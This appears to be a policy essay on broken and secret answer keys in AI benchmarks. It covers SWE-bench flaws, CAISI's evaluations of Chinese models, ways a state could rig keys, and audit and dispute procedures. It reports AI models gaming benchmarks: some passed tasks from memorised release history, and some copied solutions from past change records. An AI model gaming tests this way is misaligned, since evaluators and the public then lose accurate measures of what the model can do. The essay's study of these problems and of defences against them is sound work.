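Models that had seen the answers could still pass some of the flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called edit_only, which the task description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release history.

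OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated the flagged tasks and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks, so the true share could be higher.

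The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. With 30% of the tasks broken, no model should score above 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and cheating may explain more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark in June because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

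The table gives an example of each type of fault. The first two examples come from SWE-bench Verified and the rest from SWE-Bench Pro. The last two appear in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose author audited 100 random tasks with help from Anthropic's Claude.

| Fault | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are too strict | The tests for a change to pylint import a function called get_annotation, a name that the task never mentions | Correct code fails |
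| The task leaves out a requirement | A SymPy task describes one bug, but its tests cover three | Code that fixes the described bug fails |
| The task is misleading | An OpenLibrary task shows one space at the start of a line, but the tests expect two | Code that follows the instructions fails |
| Tests are too weak | A NodeBB task is to let invited users register without an email address, but the tests always supply one | Incomplete code can pass |
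| Tests require a mistake | A flipt test expects "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" to be false | Only wrong code passes |

OpenAI's engineers found weak tests in 9.4% of the tasks, while its agents found them in only 4.1%. The LessWrong author drew tasks at random and found that weak tests were among the most common problems. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it would pick out strict tests more often than weak ones.

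### Where a public check can replace the key

This approach works best in mathematics, when someone can state the question in Lean or the answer is an object that a program can test. Auditors then have to check each question's statement and the one checker that all the questions share. Outsiders can do both without learning any answers.

Code partly suits this kind of check. Tests try only some inputs, while a formal specification covers all of them, and a Lean proof can show that a program meets the specification. But someone has to write the specification, and it can be too weak. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Specifications and tests also leave out much of what makes code useful. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, had people judge whether code written by AI agents was good enough to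 merge into real projects, and the reviewers also looked for missing documentation and poor style.

Cyberattack tests may be the most promising case for a government worried about dangerous abilities, because an attack on a test system either works or doesn't. Wang and colleagues suggest that a researcher could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they have a working exploit without revealing it. A government could use the same method to show a rival that a hacking task can be solved.

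Programs can't check the answers to most biology questions. They can check whether a DNA sequence codes for a given protein, because the genetic code is a fixed table, but not what adult snakeflies eat or how a virus spreads. Those answers depend on observations. A biology test made only of questions that a program can check would be a poor measure of whether a model could help someone in a laboratory.

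An intelligence analyst might be asked whether another country's troop movements are preparation for an attack. Events may eventually settle that, but the evaluator needs to mark the answer now, and an analyst can judge the evidence well and still be wrong. Questions of judgement, such as which of two replies is more helpful, have no later event to settle them, so the evaluator has to rely on people's opinions.

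## Disputes, corrections and deliberate errors between states

A government that tests another country's model needs an answer key when no program can mark the answers, and it often keeps that key secret. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has evaluated several Chinese models since 2025, partly on private items, but has published no error rate for those items.

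### What governments have disclosed

CAISI's first comparison covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI (2025) then compared Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with American models on eight benchmarks. The most useful comparison for this report came in May 2026, when CAISI (2026) published DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores on public and non-public benchmarks side by side.

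| Benchmark | Public? | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
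| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | A few outsiders may have seen it | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI put it about eight months behind. One explanation is that DeepSeek chose benchmarks that suited its model. Another is that PortBench's hidden tests reject some of DeepSeek's working code, and outsiders can't rule that out because they can't read the tests.

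The first explanation is more likely, partly because the gap is also wide on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of another Chinese model, gives a PortBench score of 80% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so probably no more than about a fifth of the test cases reject correct code. Faults that affected all models equally would narrow the gap, so it would be misleading only if the faults affected the Chinese models more.

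CAISI publishes standard errors, states that it chose its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, but none of this shows whether its private reference answers are right. The Rasch model, which CAISI uses to combine scores, doesn't show this either, because it cannot represent a wrong key and treats an item with one as a very hard item. CAISI still included SWE-bench Verified in July 2026, although OpenAI had by then found serious flaws in at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks.

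The closest thing to a disclosure about private items is a late-2025 post reporting CAISI's search of its own test logs for cheating. In CAISI's non-public version of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known software flaws, the grader had accepted attacks that didn't use the intended flaw. All five models that CAISI names as benefiting are American. CAISI doesn't say how many points they gained, and it warns that its search may have missed cases. The fault looks accidental, but a faulty item like this can help one country's models more than another's.

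A joint British and American test provides even less information. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI used "a small set of public and private benchmarks" and based their overall estimate of the model's hacking ability on a single public benchmark of 41 tasks. They published no error rate either.

The international network of AI safety institutes has been more open about its faults, partly because it tests its methods more than the models. NIST reports that in an early pilot, members documented how each had run the test so that they could discuss how differences affected the results. The third exercise involved Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group adapted mostly public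 tasks on fraud and data leaks and translated them from English into eight languages. Some tasks had no agreed answer. For example, annotators disagreed about whether an AI agent behaves safely if it sends a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some translations broke the tasks because a translator had changed a name in the task but not in the software tool that the task relied on.

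Seah and colleagues report how often AI judges disagreed with human annotators on whether an agent had passed, but not how many tasks were faulty. The better judge disagreed on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, but in Mandarin Chinese they were stricter. A government that let an AI judge mark a Chinese model's Mandarin answers could therefore unintentionally understate the model's score.

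### Who gains from a wrong key

Most wrong keys are probably accidents, but a state that tests a rival's model has an interest in the result. A government gains if buyers elsewhere think a rival's model is weak. When NIST announced the first DeepSeek evaluation, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, who is responsible for CAISI, said the report was clear that "American AI dominates". Officials who want tighter export controls or a bigger testing budget gain if the rival looks close behind. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick that Chinese models might be only three to six months behind and pressed him to test them more.

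Random errors serve neither purpose well because they lower both sides' scores, so a dishonest tester would choose which keys to falsify. Suppose two models, one from each state, both answer 400 of 500 questions correctly. The tester finds 25 questions that the rival got right and its own model got wrong, and changes each key to its own model's answer. Falsifying these 5% of the keys lowers the rival's score from 80% to 75% and raises the tester's model from 80% to 85%, a 10-point gap.

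The same method can make a rival's model look more dangerous. If the tester changes the key to mark 25 of the model's wrong answers as correct, its score rises from 80% to 85%, perhaps past a limit that triggers restrictions. If the model is open-weight, the tester can download it and collect its mistakes in private.

A tester could also train its own model on the key. CAISI's set-up could raise this suspicion. It ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled, so their developers never received the private questions, but it sent the same questions to the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud-based APIs. There's no evidence that anyone trained on them, but the Chinese government could reasonably ask how CAISI knows that no one did.

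A tester with a perfect key can still mislead by publishing only the results it likes. Khanna's letter cites press reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some of its assessments, and that CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship in Chinese models. He asked Lutnick to explain.

The tested state has its own reason not to report errors in the answer key if they keep its model's score just under a limit on dangerous abilities, since correcting them could push the score over the limit. A dispute procedure that relies on the tested state to complain will therefore miss the errors that matter most for safety.

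### What exposes a rigged key

CAISI runs American and Chinese models on the same items, which is a good start, but it wouldn't reveal the 25 altered keys because the rival's model would just look worse. Adding strong models from third countries would reveal them, because most would give the rival's answer rather than the key's, and a consensus screen would flag those items. A random sample would probably work too. If reviewers open 80 of the 500 items, they have about a 99% chance of drawing at least one of the 25 and will draw four on average. Four wrong keys that all match the tester's own model would be hard to explain as accidents.

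Errors in the answer key that the tester doesn't know about can show whether its model trained on the key. Suppose reviewers find five such errors on a four-option test, and the tester's model is 90% accurate. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, it will choose the key's wrong answer to each of these questions about 3% of the time. It would match three or more of the five by chance only about once in 3,000 tests. But a model may also match the key because a wrong option is tempting, so it is fairer to compare the model with equally strong ones that could not have seen the key.

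A tester that worries about theft of its answer key can add decoys, which are short-answer items whose reference answers are wrong in a way nobody would reach by mistake. Even a model that matched each of 20 decoys 5% of the time without seeing the key would match five or more only about once in 400 tests. The tester should list the decoys in a sealed commitment beforehand and leave them out of the score. Otherwise it could pass off any embarrassing error as a decoy. Decoys won't catch a government that gives its own developer the key, since it could hand over the list of decoys too.

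Even when every key is right, the choice of questions can favour one side, and comparing the two sides' items exposes this. *中国AI被美国榜单坑惨了！换张中国考卷，千问、Kimi排名当场反转* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase, compares two indexes of office work. The American one, the Vals Index, weights four industries by their share of US GDP, so finance makes up 52.3% of the score. One of its questions asks whether Centene, an American health insurer, owes its customers a refund. The Chinese one, CKII, uses Chinese rules and workplaces. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max beat Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on the American index by 61.66% to 60.88%, but Kimi won on the Chinese index by 49.93 points to 44.58. The article promotes CKII, and a lead of less than one point on the American index may be chance. But its complaint about the Centene question is fair, because translating the question into Chinese wouldn't make it a test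 of Chinese insurance work.

Two states, A and B, could each write a test and run both states' models on both tests. Suppose A's model beats B's by 15 points on A's test and loses by 5 on B's, a swing of 20 points. With 500 items in each test, chance alone would explain a swing of about 8. A swing of 20 is a reason for reviewers to check the items on which the two models disagree, but it doesn't show whose test is unfair, or whether the cause is wrong keys, a leak or the choice of subjects.

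The tester can't tailor a key to answers it hasn't seen, so it should publish a cryptographic commitment to its items before the other side submits a model, and ideally before that model is public. Outsiders can't check CAISI's statement that it chose its benchmarks in advance. Publishing a commitment to PortBench in April 2026 would have let CAISI prove later that it hadn't changed any test cases to suit GLM-5.2, which came out in June. It wouldn't have ruled out tailoring the test cases to an earlier model from the same developer, which may make similar mistakes.

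### How India's Supreme Court settled a physics question

Once someone challenges an answer, the two sides need a way to settle it. India faced this problem in 2024 with NEET, its national entrance exam for medical schools, which about 2.33 million candidates sat. One physics question gave two statements and asked which were correct:

- Atoms are electrically neutral because they contain equal numbers of positive and negative charges.
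- Atoms of each element are stable and emit their characteristic spectrum.

The National Testing Agency's key listed option 4, that only the first statement is correct. Some candidates had chosen option 2, that both are correct, and pointed out that an older edition of the official school textbook supported that answer. The agency then gave marks for either option. Other candidates objected that this distorted the rankings.

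According to its judgment, the Supreme Court of India (2024) asked the director of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Delhi on 22 July to form a committee of three experts. The committee's three physicists reported the next day that only option 4 was right, presumably because radioactive atoms aren't stable. The agency didn't dispute this, and the court ordered it to restore the original key and recalculate the ranks. At least 420,000 candidates lost five points, according to Rediff (2024), including 44 of the 61 who had perfect scores at that stage. NDTV's *NEET UG 2024 Toppers Drop From 61 To 17 In Revised Results* (2024) reports that 17 were left in first place.

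The court held that two other remedies didn't apply. The agency's rules gave full marks to every candidate if a question was wrong or had no correct option, and a 1983 precedent required examiners to delete a question that looked ambiguous. The court reasoned that options 2 and 4 contradict each other, so they can't both be right, and that an outdated textbook doesn't make a sound question ambiguous.

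The court also had to consider whether another expert, the director of IIT Madras, was independent. He had analysed the exam data for signs of cheating, and some candidates objected because his post gave him a seat on the testing agency's general body. The court found no conflict of interest. Rival states would be right to set a stricter standard, since any formal link between the reviewer and the tester would give the loser a reason to reject the ruling.

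In the NEET case, the candidates could read the question they were disputing, and everyone had to obey the court. Neither is true of a dispute between states over a secret benchmark.

### Rules for a dispute over a secret item

**Who may challenge.** The tested state, the neutral reviewers and the tester's own specialists should all be able to challenge an item. The tester should also have to report any error it finds, even after the verdict.

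If a state could read any item it disputed, it could read the whole test by disputing everything. One compromise is to let a few cleared experts from the tested state read, in a closed room, only the items on which most of the model panel disagreed with the key. Each expert would answer the questions before seeing the key. The state would have, say, 20 challenges and would lose one only when a challenge failed. The tester would retire every item the experts had read.

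Three specialists could decide each dispute. Each side could name one, and a public random draw could pick the third from a list both sides had approved. Like an audit's adjudicators, the three wouldn't know which answer came from the key. The first two may often split along national lines, leaving the third with the deciding vote. The panel should judge which answer was right on the date of the commitment, and each question should specify which country's law or standard applies.

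Joint verdicts should leave out political items, because this process can't settle them. For example, CAISI counted how often DeepSeek's models repeated "inaccurate and misleading" narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, but the two governments disagree about which narratives those are. Physicists could settle the NEET question because its answer didn't depend on anyone's political views.

Suppose a model earned 336 marks out of 480 (70%), and the adjudicators find fault with ten items. The model had earned marks on two of the ten, and it gave the answer the adjudicators consider best on six.

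| Remedy | When it fits | Model's new score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the key and regrade | Another answer is right | 70.8% |
| Drop the item for every model | The question is ambiguous or has no answer | 71.1% |
| Give every model the mark | Rarely | 71.7% |

Giving everyone the mark for a bad question is a poor rule for measuring AI, because it raises the scores of models that can't answer questions on the subject and can push a weak model over a fixed limit. It makes some sense in a student exam, where candidates have spent time on the question.

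**How old scores change.** To regrade a model, the tester needs its original answers, but an enclave loses its contents when it shuts down. Before then, the program could save an encrypted copy of the model's answers and split the decryption key between the two states, so that neither could open it alone. After a correction, the tester would regrade every model that had taken the test and publish the old and new scores under separate version numbers, as Epoch did with FrontierMath. It should also state whether any verdict has changed, so that no model escapes a limit because of an outdated score.

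### One agreement from start to finish

Suppose country A wants to test a model from country B on 500 secret four-option biology questions, none of them too dangerous to reveal. The two countries agree that A may demand extra safeguards if the model's true accuracy is 80% or more. They also agree in advance on the review rules and on what happens if the result is undecided, and A promises to publish the verdict whatever it is. The numbers below are invented.

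A publishes a commitment to the 500 items. A panel of 30 open-weight models answers them in an enclave, and the program flags 26 keys. The program gives A the item numbers and B only the count. A's specialists reread the flagged items, withdraw 20 and defend six. A opens the withdrawn items to B to show that it didn't remove them just because it disliked them. It then commits again to the remaining 480.

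B submits its model only after this, along with a hash of the weights so that it can't substitute a weaker version. The enclave runs B's model, A's model and two from third countries on the 480 items and keeps the scores sealed.

A public random draw selects 80 items. Reviewers answer them without seeing the key, and adjudicators settle the disagreements. They find two wrong keys, which is an error rate of 2.5% with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 8.7%. The reviewers also caught 16 of 20 planted errors, so they probably miss about a fifth of real ones. Dividing the interval by 0.8 to correct for this gives a range for ε of 0.4% to 10.9%.

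The enclave combines this range with the margin of error on the sealed score, using the formula for a four-option test, to calculate a range for the model's true accuracy. The verdict is "above" if the whole range is at least 80%, "below" if the whole range is under 80%, and "undecided" otherwise. With these audit results, a score of about 83% or more would give "above", and about 68% or less would give "below". Even with a perfect key, scores between 76% and 83% would be undecided, because a 480-question test measures accuracy only to within about four points.

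B's model scored 70%. Its true accuracy could be between 66% and 82%, so the enclave releases the word "undecided" and keeps the score sealed. The agreement allows a second draw, so A opens another 120 items, and the reviewers find three more wrong keys.

| | After 80 items | After 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys found | 2 | 5 |
| 95% interval for the observed error rate | 0.3% to 8.7% | 0.8% to 5.7% |
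| Range for ε if reviewers catch 80% of errors | 0.4% to 10.9% | 1.0% to 7.2% |
| Range for the model's true accuracy | 66% to 82% | 66% to 79% |
| Verdict | Undecided | Below |

A now publishes the verdict and the scores. A's model gave the wrong keyed answer on one of the five items with wrong keys. One of the third-country models did the same, so there's no sign that A's model trained on the key. Correcting the five keys gives B's model three more marks and raises its score to 70.6%, which doesn't change the verdict.

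B gains if the reviewers find few errors here, because each error they find raises the estimate of its model's ability. Reviewers named by B might therefore let wrong keys pass, and planted errors are the main protection against that. The second round should include more than twenty planted errors, because if the reviewers really caught only 60% of errors, the top of the final range would be 81% and the verdict would still be undecided.

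The audit uses up 220 of the 500 questions, which would cost about $44,000 to replace at GPQA's prices. If the verdict had still been undecided, the two countries would have followed the rule they agreed on at the start. If the test is for a dangerous ability, it would be sensible to apply the safeguards until a new test settles the matter, but if the result could trigger a trade penalty, it would be fairer not to impose it.

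### Would rivals ever accept this?

The record so far supports the sceptical view that no rival state will sign such an agreement. CAISI doesn't need China's consent to test an open-weight model, because it can download the weights. Members of the international network cooperate willingly, and China wasn't among the nine participants in its third exercise. Even the Google DeepMind enclave pilot, between organisations that wanted it to succeed, took a lot of joint work. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing power, had become the main obstacle. A Chinese developer would also have to trust enclave hardware from American companies such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA.

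I don't expect the United States and China to reach the full agreement for some time, but a tester can carry out much of it alone. It can publish a commitment before it tests a model, pay outside specialists to check a random sample afterwards, and publish the sample and the number of errors. CAISI says it plans to publish a fuller description of PortBench, and that description could include an error rate.

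The alternative is a verdict that neither side can check, so each will believe the figure that suits it. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the American frontier in May 2026, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 percent in October. Both could be right, because months and percentages are different measures, but neither figure will persuade anyone who distrusts its source. This distrust does little harm to companies choosing a model, because they can run their own tests. If a verdict of "above" meant restrictions on the tested state, that state would deny the result, and the tester could defend it only by revealing its questions.

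A government that tests a rival's model also has a selfish reason to check its answer key. If it never does, it may clear a model that is more dangerous than its score suggests.
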